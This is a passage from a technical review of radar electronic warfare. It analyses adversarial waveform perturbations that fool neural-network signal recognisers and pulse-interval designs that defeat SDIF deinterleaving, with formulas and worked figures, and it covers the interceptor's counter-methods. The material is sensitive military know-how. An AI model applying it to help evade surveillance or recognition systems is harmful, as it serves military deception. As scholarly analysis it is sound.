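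An experiment with real transmitters suggests how much this matters, though it used communication signals. In *Low-Interception Waveform*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2022) built a perturbation with about 1% of the signal's power that lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to almost zero in simulation without channel noise. Channel noise easily spoiled the effect. They then cut the number of iterations from 100 to 10, so that the perturbation was less finely fitted to the network, and scaled it up to about 10% of the signal's power. When the signals were sent through software-defined radios at high signal-to-noise ratios, the classifier was about 15% accurate on the altered signals and about 80% accurate on the unaltered ones.

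## Waveforms that mislead a recogniser and still work as radar

An emitter that alters its pulse to mislead an interceptor must still be able to find targets with that pulse. Zhang and colleagues, from the same Beijing group as Ma and colleagues, set out to meet both requirements. Their journal received the paper in May 2023, before Ma and colleagues' work appeared, and published it in July 2024, so the two projects were more nearly parallel than the publication dates suggest. How well the method works depends on what a radar needs from a pulse.

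### What a radar needs from a pulse

A radar needs energy above all. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of range, so a radar that halves its pulse energy keeps 84% of its detection range. It also needs bandwidth to separate targets at similar ranges.

The compressed echo should have low sidelobes, which are the smaller peaks on either side of the main peak. The sidelobes of a strong echo, such as one from a hillside, can hide a weak target nearby. A 13-element Barker code gives a main peak of height 13 and sidelobes no higher than 1, which is at least 22.3 dB below the main peak.

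The pulse should also tolerate Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by a target's motion. At 10 GHz, a target approaching at 300 m/s shifts the echo by 20 kHz. Over a 100 µs pulse, the echo's phase drifts by two full cycles relative to the filter. This drift makes the contributions to a Barker code's peak cancel out, while a chirp that sweeps 10 MHz still produces a peak, about 30 m from the true range.

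The last requirement, constant amplitude, comes from the transmitter. Many radars run their amplifiers in saturation because this is efficient. A saturated amplifier stays at full power even if its input varies a little, so it would remove a perturbation made of amplitude changes. Designers therefore often require constant amplitude from the start. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete spectrum cover signal waveform design and generation method*, did so for cover pulses, which a radar sends on other frequencies ahead of its real pulse to lure a jammer.

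### What a small perturbation costs

Let s be the original pulse, with energy E, and let δ be a perturbation with energy E/10 that is uncorrelated with s. If the transmitter's total energy is fixed, it has to scale the sum down:

x = (s + δ)/√1.1.

The perturbation δ contributes nothing to the peak output of a filter matched to s alone. The signal-to-noise ratio falls to 1/1.1, or 0.909, of its former value, a loss of 0.41 dB. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the signal-to-noise ratio, so it falls by about 2.35%. An aircraft previously detectable at 100 km is now detectable at 97.6 km.

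A radar that matches its filter to x instead loses nothing, because a matched filter's output depends only on the total energy. This assumes that the energy is fixed, which under a peak power limit is true only of changes in phase.

Suppose the emitter turns the phase of half the samples forward by 17.5° and the phase of the other half back by 17.5°. The perturbation then has a tenth of the energy of the part that still matches s, as in the example, and the amplitude stays constant. Alternatively, the emitter could raise the amplitude of half the samples by 31.6% and lower the rest by 31.6%. The perturbation has the same relative energy, but the peaks are now 1.73 times as powerful. If the amplifier was already at its limit, the emitter must turn the whole pulse down until the peaks fit:

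| Change to the pulse | Filter matched to | Signal-to-noise loss | Range loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase, ±17.5° | original pulse | 0.41 dB | 2.35% |
| Phase, ±17.5° | altered pulse | none | none |
| Amplitude, ±31.6% | original pulse | 2.39 dB | 12.8% |
| Amplitude, ±31.6% | altered pulse | 1.97 dB | 10.7% |

An attacker can restrict the gradient to phase without much trouble. If a sample has amplitude A and phase φ, then I = A cos φ and Q = A sin φ, and the chain rule gives

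∂L/∂φ = I · ∂L/∂Q − Q · ∂L/∂I.

A step along this gradient changes φ but not A. In practice, the transmitter's filters would smooth sudden jumps in phase, which would reintroduce some variation in amplitude.

Phase changes also degrade the radar's performance, because they disturb the sidelobes. Suppose the emitter shifts the phases of successive elements in the 13-element Barker code alternately by +17.5° and −17.5°. With the original filter, the radar loses 0.41 dB at the peak, and its highest sidelobe rises from 22.3 dB to 16.8 dB below the peak. A filter matched to the altered code recovers the 0.41 dB, but the highest sidelobe is then only 15.1 dB below the peak. A careful designer could find phase changes that do less damage than this crude alternation, though each requirement on radar performance leaves fewer perturbations to choose from.

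If s is a chirp and δ looks like noise, the Doppler shift from a moving target leaves the chirp's contribution to the peak almost intact but can destroy that of δ. The part of the x-matched filter that corresponds to δ then lets in noise but adds no signal. At worst the loss is 0.83 dB, twice the loss with the original filter. A radar designed to detect fast targets may therefore perform better with the original filter, despite its 0.41 dB loss.

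### The network-stealth waveform

Zhang and colleagues' method, like Ma and colleagues' second algorithm, repeatedly changes the short-time Fourier transform of the radar's signal until the recognition network makes an error, then converts the result back into a waveform. It differs in using an improved inverse transform. According to the abstract, the signal resisted recognition and noise in simulation, and the radar could still compress its echoes.

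Zhang and colleagues tested the attack with Barker, Costas and chirp signals against VGG16, ResNet18 and a basic convolutional network. They list results at seven signal-to-noise ratios from −10 to 10 dB and for an ideal signal, presumably one without noise. For the ideal signal, the attack succeeded in 84.19% of cases against VGG16, 74.08% against ResNet18 and 85.19% against the basic network. Across all conditions, the success rates ranged from 71.58% to 94.18%.

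Each rate is the product of three others. Given the steps of the method, these probably measure how often the edited transform fools the network, how often the waveform made from it still does, and how often that waveform continues to do so in noise. If so, converting the transform to a waveform lost at most about 6.5% of the successes. That would be a good result, since an edited transform often doesn't correspond to any signal.

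Heavier noise did not consistently weaken the attack. Against ResNet18 it succeeded more often at −10 dB (93.33%) than on the ideal signal. The noise alone may have caused some of the extra errors.

The results on amplitude are less encouraging for a radar. Zhang and colleagues measured the peak-to-average power ratio of the generated signals. A pulse of constant amplitude has a ratio of 1, or 0 dB. For the ideal chirp, they report 1.40 with VGG16, 3.77 with ResNet18 and 7.14 with the basic network. They do not say whether these figures are plain ratios or decibels, but the conclusion is much the same either way. An amplifier already at its peak limit would have to reduce its average power accordingly. Even with a filter matched to the new pulse, this would reduce the radar's range by about 8% in the VGG16 case. With the basic network, the reduction would be about 34% if the figures are decibels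 and 39% if they are plain ratios. The method evidently changes amplitude a good deal, and against some networks the loss would be far greater than the 0.41 dB in the worked example.

The ratios also depend on noise in a way that is hard to reconcile with a real transmitter. With VGG16, the chirp's ratio rose from 1.40 for the ideal signal to 5.78 at −10 dB, but noise in the interceptor's receiver cannot change what the radar has transmitted. The algorithm may have made larger edits in heavy noise, but it seems more likely that it started from an already noisy signal and left that noise in the waveform. If so, the waveform at −10 dB would be mostly noise, which a radar operator would probably not want to transmit, and the ideal-signal results are the ones that matter.

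Transfer was uneven here too. Zhang and colleagues computed the waveform on one network and tested it on seven others. The success rates averaged 39% with VGG16 as the surrogate and 61% with either ResNet18 or the basic network. The 21 rates ranged from 22.22% to 78.89%, and five were well above the two-thirds that would result if a network labelled everything as one of the three types.

An earlier method, used as a baseline, never exceeded 14.92%. This baseline was weak, fooling even its own surrogates at most 10.38% of the time, so the large margin over it is only weak evidence that the new method is good.

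One way to control the damage to the radar is to include it in the calculation. *Adaptive LPD Radar Waveform Design with Generative Deep Learning* (2024) does this for a different purpose, which is to avoid detection. A generating network learns to imitate the background of radio signals, and a penalty based on the ambiguity function keeps the waveform useful. The ambiguity function gives the matched filter's output for every combination of delay and Doppler shift, so it covers resolution, sidelobes and Doppler tolerance together. The waveforms were up to 90% less detectable than traditional ones, and the designers could trade detectability against sensing accuracy. An attack on a recogniser could use the same device by maximising

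L(f(x), y) − λ · A(x),

where A(x) measures how far the pulse's ambiguity function is from the desired one and λ sets how much the radar cares.

### A jammer's perturbation after the matched filter

The most detailed published figures on how a perturbation affects pulse compression come from Xing and colleagues (October 2026). They studied the reverse case, in which a jammer perturbs the false targets it sends to a radar to deceive the radar's network. The matched filter belongs to the radar under attack, so the jammer cannot adapt it to the altered signal as an emitter could adapt its own.

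Xing and colleagues define two measures of fidelity. Let y be the filter's output for the original jamming and y′ its output for the perturbed jamming. Peak attenuation is

10 log₁₀(max|y|² / max|y′|²),

so a positive value means that the strongest false target has become weaker. Noise floor lift is

10 log₁₀(Σ|y′|² / Σ|y|²),

where the sums cover the ranges outside the main peak and its nearest sidelobes. It measures how much of the perturbation ends up spread across the rest of the range profile.

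The simulated radar pulse is a chirp lasting 20 µs with a bandwidth of 10 MHz, and the attack may change each I and Q value by at most 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The algorithm averages the gradient over randomly distorted copies of the signal. It makes each copy by randomly cutting the signal into three pieces, distorting each piece separately and rejoining them. The relation between the pieces changes from copy to copy, so the perturbation cannot rely on a pattern that runs through the whole signal and that perhaps only the surrogate uses.

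Without the cutting, the attack fooled networks other than the surrogate 47.26% of the time. Cutting into three pieces raised this to 67.46%, and cutting into ten raised it to 69.71%. The success rate for transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, where the older momentum attack did badly, reached 52.73%.

For jamming that consists of many false targets, Xing and colleagues report a peak attenuation of 0.000 dB and a noise floor lift of 5.812 dB. The zero is less impressive than it looks because they add the perturbation without reducing the original signal, so even an uncorrelated perturbation would leave the peak almost unchanged. The 0.41 dB in the worked example arises only because the emitter has to divide a fixed amount of energy between the signal and the perturbation. Even so, a random perturbation of this size would usually move the peak by roughly a hundredth of a decibel.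 An exact zero may mean that the comparison scaled each output to its own peak, in which case the measure could not have shown a loss.

A rise of 5.812 dB multiplies the floor's power by 3.8. Xing and colleagues consider this tolerable for a constant false alarm rate detector, which sets its threshold at a fixed multiple of the average power at nearby ranges. Such a detector would avoid excess false alarms by raising its threshold, but weak targets could then fall below it. Those missed targets would not be a problem for a jammer. But if a radar put a similar perturbation on its own pulse and kept its original filter, every strong ground echo would raise the floor, possibly hiding the radar's targets.

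The algorithm needs 0.80 s per signal, which Xing and colleagues acknowledge is too slow for a jammer that has to respond within microseconds. The delay is less of a problem for a radar, which knows its own waveforms and can compute the altered ones days in advance.

### Codes that networks confuse without an attack

Zhang and colleagues' three signal types look quite different in an image, but the polyphase codes look more alike. Huang (2023) tested a classifier on simulated LPI waveforms at −10, −15, −18 and −20 dB, with 100 signals of each type. At every noise level, the classifier made more errors on P1 and P4 than on any other type, which Huang attributes to the similarity of their phase codes.

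If 16-element P1 and P4 codes start at the same phase, their phases never differ by more than 45°. In P4, the first four phase changes between elements are −168.75°, −146.25°, −123.75° and −101.25°, and each later change is also 22.5° higher than the one before. In P1, the first four changes are all −135°, the average of those four P4 changes, and the next four are all −45°. P4's frequency therefore rises steadily, while P1's rises in steps along the same ramp.

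A filter matched to P1 therefore works nearly as well on P4. The loss is 0.38 dB for these 16-element codes and smaller for longer ones. In the terms of the worked example, a perturbation with about 9% of the energy of the matching part turns a P1 pulse into a P4 pulse of constant amplitude. An operator who wants the interceptor to classify the pulse as P4 can transmit P4, without using a surrogate network or computing a gradient.

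The interceptor loses little by confusing the two polyphase codes, since they have nearly the same bandwidth and serve similar purposes. If the distinction matters little for naming the radar, the interceptor can simply merge the two classes. A high success rate among polyphase codes is therefore weaker evidence that an attack is useful than the same rate between a chirp and a Barker code.

Confusion between waveforms also depends on how the interceptor prepares the image. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-pulse Modulation Recognition of LPI Radar Signals Based on Improved MobileNet*, trained the same network on differently prepared images of twelve simulated codes. At −8 dB, the network confused P1, P3 and P4 noticeably more without the steps that clean and crop the image. It also confused P1 with P4 more when the images came from the short-time Fourier transform instead of a transform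 with finer resolution. An attack tested on a plain short-time Fourier image may therefore succeed partly because of the interceptor's choice of image.

The pattern extends beyond the P codes. *AIMC-Spec* (Cocks, Dreo and colleagues, 2026) compares five recognition methods on 30 simulated modulations, 15 based on frequency and 15 on phase, at signal-to-noise ratios from −6 to 6 dB. The methods recognised frequency modulation more reliably, especially in heavy noise. A frequency sweep appears as a clear line in the image, whereas a phase jump appears only as a faint break or change of texture. Emitters that already use phase codes are therefore harder for image-based recognisers to identify.

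An interceptor can reduce that advantage by using the phase of the transform, which ordinary images discard. Cocks and colleagues cite a study by Bhatti and colleagues in which a transformer given these phase images recognised Barker, Frank and P1 to P4 codes with 93% accuracy at −16 dB. A waveform designed to fool a network that uses only magnitudes might well fail against the transformer.

### Reflections, receivers and timing

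Radar studies have tested only some of the changes a pulse undergoes between the emitter and the interceptor's network. Xing and colleagues simulated timing and phase errors by taking 256 signals that had already fooled the surrogate and either shifting them by up to 30 samples in either direction or rotating their phase by any angle. They then ran the signals through the surrogate again. To exclude errors caused by the distortion alone, they counted only cases in which the network still classified the unperturbed signal correctly after the same distortion. Their attack succeeded in all of these cases, while the success rates of older attacks fell to about 72% at some settings.

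This is good evidence that a perturbation need not depend on exact timing, but only for the network they computed it for. The shift was also circular, so samples pushed off the end of the recording reappeared at the beginning. A real receiver that starts late loses the beginning of the pulse and records something else at the end. They did not vary the receiver's bandwidth, and they leave multipath, in which reflections add delayed copies of the signal, to later work.

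Multipath makes recognition harder even without an attack. One study cited by Cocks and colleagues reached 81% accuracy on twelve classes at −10 dB with simulated multipath, while two others reached 91.17% and 95.5% with the same number of classes and noise level. The three studies used different private datasets, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of multipath. Cocks and colleagues' own dataset includes only white noise, but they plan to add multipath and fading in later releases.

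Such attacks could build on an existing dataset of real transmissions. White, Hosford and Ritchie (2026), in *RadarML*, sent more than 600,000 pulses across an anechoic chamber at 2.4 GHz and recorded each one on three receiver channels with different amplifiers, which gave about two million recordings. They did not test any attack, and their set-up made recognition easier because the chamber's walls absorb reflections, a single device transmitted and received, and each recording was timed so that the pulse fell in the middle. Still, an altered pulse sent through the same equipment would pass through a real transmitter, and comparing the three channels would show whether its effect depends on the receiver's amplifier.

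## Pulse timing designed to defeat deinterleaving

A radar can also mislead a recogniser by using pulse repetition intervals (PRIs) that disrupt deinterleaving, without changing the signal within any pulse. If the interceptor splits one radar's pulses between two trains, or never assembles them into a train, even a robust classifier receives the wrong input. Timing designs therefore differ from attacks on networks that receive correctly separated trains.

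Most published designs target the sequential difference histogram (SDIF), an algorithm that uses no neural network. Milojević and Popović published it in 1992, and it is still widely used because it is simple and fast.

### How the sequential difference histogram works

SDIF uses only arrival times. It subtracts each arrival time from the next, sorts these first-order differences into narrow bins and counts how many fall in each. If the only radar present has a constant PRI, all the differences fall into one bin. When other pulses arrive between that radar's pulses, its PRI may appear only among the second-order differences, measured from each pulse to the second pulse after it, or among higher-order differences.

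Take again the two radars with PRIs of 1,000 and 700 µs, whose pulses arrive at 0, 250, 950, 1,000, 1,650, 2,000, 2,350 and 3,000 µs. Among the first-order differences, 350 and 650 µs each occur twice, by coincidence. Among the second-order differences, the true PRIs of 700 and 1,000 µs each occur twice. Eight pulses are too few to tell coincidence from regularity, so SDIF works on much longer recordings and compares each bin with a threshold:

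T(τ) = a(E − C)e^(−τ/kN).

Here τ is the time difference that the bin represents, E is the number of pulses, C is the order and N is the number of bins. Engineers set the constants a and k by experiment. E − C is the number of differences at that order, so 100 pulses have 99 first-order differences and 98 second-order ones. The exponential comes from treating a dense mixture of pulses as random arrivals. Long gaps are then rare, so a bin for a long interval needs fewer counts to stand out.

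When a bin exceeds the threshold, SDIF takes the bin's interval as a candidate PRI, after checking that it is not a multiple of a shorter one. It then searches for three pulses in a row with that spacing. If it finds them, it follows the train through the recording, removes those pulses and starts again on the rest. Otherwise, it tries the remaining candidates and then the next difference order. It stops when fewer than five pulses are left.

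Suppose a radar sends 100 pulses 200 µs apart, and the interceptor uses 1 µs bins with a = 0.8 and kN = 250. All 99 first-order differences land in one bin, where the threshold is 35.6, so SDIF finds the radar at once. Now let each interval take one of the 25 values from 188 to 212 µs at random. The 99 differences spread over 25 bins, with about four in each. The fullest bin at each order is the central one:

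| Order | Central difference (µs) | Expected count | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.0 | 35.6 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.9 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 600 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 800 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

By the fifth order, the threshold has dropped below the expected count, so SDIF does find a candidate. But a search for pulses 1,000 ± 1 µs apart would seldom find more than three or four.

### Spreading the intervals

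*Research on the SDIF Failure Principle for RF Stealth Radar Signal Design* (2022), by Jinwei Jia and colleagues at the Army Engineering University in Shijiazhuang, turns this weakness into a design rule. Suppose the intervals spread evenly over the range from τ₀ to τ₁, in steps of z. Each value then receives about Ez/(τ₁ − τ₀) differences, which is below the first-order threshold whenever

τ < kN ln(a(τ₁ − τ₀)/z).

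Jia and colleagues condense this into the statement that SDIF fails when the range of intervals is more than 20 times the step. They simulated 1,000 pulses with N = 2,500, k = 0.1 and a = 0.8. The thresholds below follow from their formula:

| Intervals (µs) | Differences per value | Threshold | What SDIF found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 999 | 536 | 100 |
| 100 and 110 | 500 | 536 and 515 | nothing |
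| 100 and 210 | 500 | 536 and 345 | 210 only |
| 150 and 210 | 500 | 439 and 345 | both |
| 100 to 200, in steps of 1 | 10 | 359 to 536 | nothing |

Only the last design is convincing, because its counts are far below the threshold and Jia and colleagues checked it up to the fourth order. SDIF did find a dwell-and-switch radar that used five PRIs in groups of ten pulses.

The failure at 100 and 110 µs is much less robust. Jia and colleagues show only the first-order histogram for it. If the two intervals alternate, every second-order difference is 210 µs, and the complete algorithm would detect the radar at the second-order step because 998 differences fall in a bin with a threshold of 345.

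The ratio a radar needs grows with its PRI and depends on the interceptor's settings, so 20 is not a general constant either. *Design of Multi-Parameter Compound Modulated RF Stealth Anti-Sorting Signals* (2022), from the same group, tests the rule at a PRI of about 1,250 µs, with kN = 500 and steps of 2 µs. With a range of 40 µs, each value had about 50 differences against a threshold of 63 to 68, and SDIF failed. With a range of 30 µs, each value had about 67 differences against nearly the same threshold, and SDIF succeeded. Under these settings, a ratio of 2 would be enough at a PRI of 200 µs, but at 2,000 µs the ratio would have to exceed 68.

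In this test the interceptor could have responded by widening its bins. They were 0.5 µs wide, so each interval value had its own bin. A 10 µs bin would have held about five values and 250 differences, well above the same threshold. Jia and colleagues cite an improved SDIF that uses overlapping bins and sorts jittered signals much better. But wider bins also collect more coincidences from other radars, and they help less against an interval range as broad as 100 to 200 µs.

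Jia and colleagues also tested their design on equipment, with a signal generator feeding a reconnaissance receiver by cable rather than over the air. The receiver combined several sorting algorithms, and they mention no other radar in the stream. They did 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulses each, with intervals that followed the design rule over a range of 100 to 300 µs. The receiver assembled more than five pulses in 163 runs, and they count the other 83.7% as successes for the radar. Ordinary random jitter over the same range had a success rate of zero.

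Much of the contrast comes from the criterion, which counts a run against the radar even if the receiver assembles only six pulses out of 1,000, hardly a recovery of the radar's signal. The zero for jitter therefore means that the receiver always found at least a fragment. The success rate alone doesn't show whether it found much more.

### Clustering before the timing analysis

A radar whose pulses can't be sorted by timing may still have a recognisable frequency and direction. Interceptors commonly group pulses by frequency, width and direction of arrival before analysing the timing within each group. The second design from Jia's team addresses both stages.

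For the first stage, it targets k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with a set of cluster centres, assigns each pulse to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its pulses and repeats until the groups stop changing. Because k-means requires the number of clusters in advance, the assumed interceptor first runs a density-based method, data-field clustering, to estimate that number and the starting centres.

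A radar can counter clustering by transmitting one group of pulses with parameters in one range and then jumping to another range. The centres of the ranges must be more than (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2 apart, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are their widths, so that the ranges do not overlap. For example, a radar might send pulses between 9,390 and 9,410 MHz and then between 9,430 and 9,450 MHz. The centres are 40 MHz apart, more than the required 20, so the clustering may report two radars. Ranges that meet this condition could still look like one broad cluster if the gap between them is very narrow.

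In simulation, data-field clustering split one radar's pulses into three clusters, whichever two of frequency, pulse width and direction it used. When the signal's parameters were chosen without the rule, it found two clusters if it used frequency with either of the others, but correctly found one if it used width and direction.

The weak point of the clustering attack is Jia and colleagues' assumption that a phased-array antenna lets the radar make its direction of arrival jump as well. Steering a beam changes how strongly the radar illuminates the interceptor, but the pulses still come from the same place. A radar would need transmitters at several sites to produce widely separated directions. Without them, an interceptor with a good direction finder could give direction more weight and undo much of the attack.

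The way the design varies pulse width is a second weakness. Jia and colleagues keep the pause between pulses fixed, so a longer interval brings a longer pulse. An interceptor that measured from the end of each pulse to the start of the next would therefore find the same value every time, and could build its histogram from those measurements.

### Chaotic intervals

The design uses a hyperchaotic generator to choose the individual intervals. The generator is a deterministic rule whose output looks random and changes completely after a tiny change in the starting value. It produces two linked sequences, x for the PRI and y for the carrier frequency. Each PRI is t₀ + xₙΔt, where t₀ is the centre of the current range and Δt is the largest deviation from it. The radar's own receiver can run the same rule to predict the PRI and carrier frequency.

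The generator also discards any value too close to the previous one. Random draws sometimes produce several nearly equal intervals in a row, and SDIF, which tolerates small timing errors, could misidentify those pulses as a short regular train. This filter may explain why the designs did better than ordinary jitter over the same range.

Much of the evaluation concerns the generator. Its raw million-value sequences passed all 15 tests in a standard randomness suite from NIST, the American standards institute. Its Lyapunov exponent, which is positive when nearby starting values diverge, was above zero at all but one setting tried. Generating a million values took 0.011 and 0.042 seconds longer than with two classical chaotic rules. These results suggest the generator is good, but any good random-number generator would pass the same tests. The filter applied afterwards makes the sequence less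 random by preventing successive intervals from being close together. A learned deinterleaver might be able to exploit that.

The sorting test used 1,000 pulses with PRIs between 1,500 and 2,500 µs. No bin exceeded the threshold at the first order, but some did at the second, third and fourth orders, never with more than five pulses. These crossings are unsurprising because the threshold is only 0.27 at 4,000 µs, a typical second-order difference here, so a single pair of pulses exceeds it. In a separate comparison of simulated signals, a randomly jittered signal crossed the threshold in many places and the chaotic one in only a few, though Jia and colleagues do not say how many.

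### Decoys, jitter and intervals that deceive

Adding pulses is another way to disturb the timing. *Pulse interference method against PRI sorting* (2019), by Nan and colleagues, proposes interference pulses that disrupt the sequence of arrival times. Suppose a radar with a PRI of 1,000 µs adds one decoy at a random moment in every interval. The first-order differences become irregular, but each real pulse is exactly two places after the last, so the second-order histogram has a clear peak at 1,000 µs. If the radar varies the number of decoys, the differences equal to the true PRI are spread over several orders, and no single histogram contains them all. Each convincing decoy needs about as much transmitter energy as a real pulse.

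Jitter moves existing pulses at random without adding any. An optimised design instead calculates the intervals to exploit a known weakness in the sorting algorithm, as Jia and colleagues do with their spread. *Design Technology of RF Stealth Radar Signal* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes large jumps in PRI between groups of pulses to make a radar warning receiver estimate the wrong PRI rather than find no PRI. The paper reports success in simulation and experiment.

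Optimisation can go further and produce false radars. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Radar Signal Deinterleaving Method Against Counterreconnaissance Deception Jamming*, describe patterns in which some of the intervals add up to the same total as the rest. One of their examples has intervals in the ratio 2:5:7. With intervals of 20, 50 and 70 µs, the pulses leave at

0, 20, 70, 140, 160, 210, 280, 300, 350 µs and so on.

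Since 20 + 50 = 70, the pulses at 0, 70, 140, 210, 280 and 350 µs form a train with a constant PRI of 70 µs. A sorting algorithm that finds and removes this train is left with pulses at 20, 160 and 300 µs, which form a second train with a constant PRI of 140 µs. The interceptor records two radars with constant PRIs, although the only radar present uses neither pattern. A classifier would then receive two pulse trains with no obvious errors.

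The same method works with sliding intervals. In the sequence 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 µs, the first three and the last two each add up to 150 µs. Xie and colleagues also derive a version for intervals that follow a sine wave. The pattern needs at least three intervals.

### The frame-period reply

Xie and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese military's Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou, studied these patterns to defeat them. Their method looks for the frame period, the time after which the whole pattern repeats. In the example, it is 20 + 50 + 70 = 140 µs.

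The method first counts the time differences of all orders together and keeps those that occur often enough. The threshold must allow for lost pulses, because a receiver that misses a share ε of the pulses at random detects both pulses of a pair with probability (1 − ε)². At 50% loss, about a quarter of the pairs remain. Xie and colleagues set the minimum share at 0.1762, three standard deviations below one quarter. A second threshold rises with the number of pulses in the stream, to exclude differences that occur by chance.

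Both 70 and 140 µs pass this stage. What separates them is how many pulses take part. Every pulse in the pattern has a partner 140 µs later, so the pairs cover the recording three times over. The pairs 70 µs apart form a single chain and cover it only once. For a frame of n intervals, two measures express the difference:

overlap rate ≈ n(1 − ε)² and autocorrelation ≈ n(1 − ε)³.

The overlap rate is the total time the pairs span, divided by the length of the recording. The autocorrelation reflects how often the second pulse of one pair is also the first pulse of another, which requires three surviving pulses instead of two. These compact forms are equivalent to the sums Xie and colleagues derive.

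When few pulses are lost, the autocorrelation alone distinguishes a true frame period, for which it exceeds 1, from a single chain, for which it stays below 1. But at 30% loss, a frame of two intervals has an autocorrelation of only 0.69. The method then uses the difference between the measures, nε(1 − ε)², which is 0.147 for the single chain and 0.294 for the frame of two. A candidate passes if its autocorrelation exceeds 1 or this difference exceeds 0.1774.

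The pulse search uses only the accepted periods, so it doesn't remove pulses for the false 70 µs train. It finds three trains with a PRI of 140 µs, starting at 0, 20 and 70 µs. Finally, the method checks whether the trains come from the same radar. One clock controls all of a radar's pulses, so the delay between two of its trains stays nearly constant, while the delay between trains from different radars drifts. The method merges trains with a steady delay and recovers the three original intervals.

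Xie and colleagues tested the method in 1,000 simulated runs per condition. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of sorted pulses that are correct with the share of radar pulses recovered, and gave credit only when the method recovered the PRI pattern correctly. Its F1 never fell below 96.5% against the deceptive patterns. The F1 of the older cumulative difference histogram, which adds up the counts from successive orders, fell to zero in every case.

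SDIF did better than that, but it scored at most 36.2% on every deceptive pattern except a sliding pattern of six intervals, where it scored 76.5% at 5% pulse loss and 98.4% at 20%. The deception affected SDIF less because the false interval appears at different orders, which SDIF counts separately. In the 20, 50 and 70 µs pattern, for example, 70 µs is sometimes one interval and sometimes the sum of two. When Xie and colleagues lowered SDIF's threshold to make it more sensitive, it detected the false trains and its score dropped to zero.

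The claim that the method copes with up to 50% pulse loss may not hold for the deceptive patterns, which Xie and colleagues tested only at 5% and 20% loss. At 50% loss, the method scored 98.64% on constant PRIs, against 66.31% for the cumulative histogram. On pairs of radars with the same period, its lowest score was 95.31% across losses of 10% to 40%.

A more basic limit is that the method needs a repeating pattern, and chaotic intervals have no frame period to find, at least within a recording of ordinary length. The method therefore works against deceptive staggers but not against designs that prevent SDIF from finding anything.

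### Untested neural deinterleavers

Neural deinterleavers have no SDIF threshold to evade, so pulse timing designed to defeat SDIF may not affect them. Researchers have tested them mostly against unintentional errors in the pulse data, such as missing and false pulses. *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving* lists a transformer that reached 89% accuracy on four radars with 80% of pulses lost, and a recurrent network that reached 72.4% on three radars with 30% missing and 30% false pulses. The review lists no results for resistance to adversarial attack, which it describes as a problem for future research.

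*Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* tests a transformer on constant, staggered and jittered PRIs, but not on any designed to defeat it. The transformer maps pulses from the same radar to nearby points in an abstract space, where a clustering algorithm then groups them. On a public synthetic dataset, with about nine active radars in each window of 256 pulses, its best F1 score was 0.58. On simpler simulated streams, it scored about 0.75 with 30% of pulses lost. In separate tests, encoding each pulse's actual arrival time instead of its order in the sequence raised F1 from 0.37 to 0.87. The network evidently relies heavily on timing, so timing designed to confuse it could well reduce its accuracy, although it also receives each pulse's frequency, width, direction and amplitude.

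One of its variants is developed in a way that a deceptive stagger might exploit. During development, this variant favours versions of the network that sort pulses into groups with regular intervals, measured by the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. In the example above, the true train of 20, 50 and 70 µs scores 0.44 and the two false trains score zero, which is perfectly regular, so the measure would favour a network that makes the mistake the stagger is meant to cause. The measure is not used once the network is in operation, and nobody has published a test of whether a stagger can exploit it.

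Networks that ignore timing should be immune to these designs. *Radar Sensor Signal Deinterleaving Through the Use of a Hypergeometrical Divide Algorithm* cites a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues that identifies the source of each pulse from its descriptor word, without using the PRI. Such a network lacks useful evidence, however, and a radar could attack it by changing frequency and pulse width.

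### What irregular timing costs the radar

The PRI determines how far a radar can see without confusion. An echo must return before the next pulse leaves, which limits the unambiguous range to cT/2, where c is the speed of light and T is the PRI. The PRI also limits the velocities that a radar can measure from the change in an echo's phase between pulses. The limit is λ/4T towards or away from the radar, where λ is the wavelength. At 10 GHz, the two limits pull in opposite directions:

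| PRI (µs) | Unambiguous range (km) | Unambiguous velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | ±75 |
| 200 | 30 | ±37.5 |
| 1,000 | 150 | ±7.5 |

Some variation in PRI helps a radar detect ambiguous ranges. An echo from 40 km takes 267 µs to return. With a PRI of 200 µs, the radar measures the delay from the next pulse and places the target at 10 km. With a PRI of 150 µs, it places the target at 17.5 km. The two readings differ, which shows that the range is ambiguous. Dwell-and-switch radars use this effect, but they hold each PRI for a group of pulses so that they can combine the echoes within the group.

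Changing the PRI at every pulse makes distant echoes appear at a different range each time. The radar can therefore no longer remove echoes from distant ground by subtracting one pulse's echoes from the next.

Irregular pulse intervals degrade velocity measurement even at short range. At 10 GHz, an aircraft approaching at 10 m/s shifts the phase by 24° over a 100 µs interval and by 48° over 200 µs. The fast Fourier transform, the standard way to measure Doppler shift, assumes equal intervals and therefore equal steps in phase. Correcting for the known transmission times restores the peak but leaves high sidelobes. With 64 pulses at very irregular times, the sidelobes average about 1/64 of the peak's power, or 18 dB below it. If the ground echo in the same range cell is 40 dB stronger than the aircraft's, its sidelobes still average 22 dB above the aircraft's peak.

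Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Chaotic Mapping-Based Anti-Sorting Radio Frequency Stealth Signals*, acknowledge that the Fourier transform cannot measure velocity with their chaotic signals, whose PRI and carrier both jump. They instead use compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from few measurements by assuming that most of its components are zero. The radar calculates the echo phases that a target would produce at each possible range and velocity. An algorithm picks the range and velocity whose phases best match the echoes, subtracts that contribution and repeats. In their simulations, this recovered the targets' range and velocity. The assumption that most components are zero suits a few aircraft against an empty sky, but ground clutter can occupy many combinations of range and velocity at once.

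A deceptive stagger burdens the radar much less, because many radars already stagger their intervals and the pattern still repeats. However, the frame-period method detects that repetition.

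## Pulse parameters chosen to mislead a learned jammer

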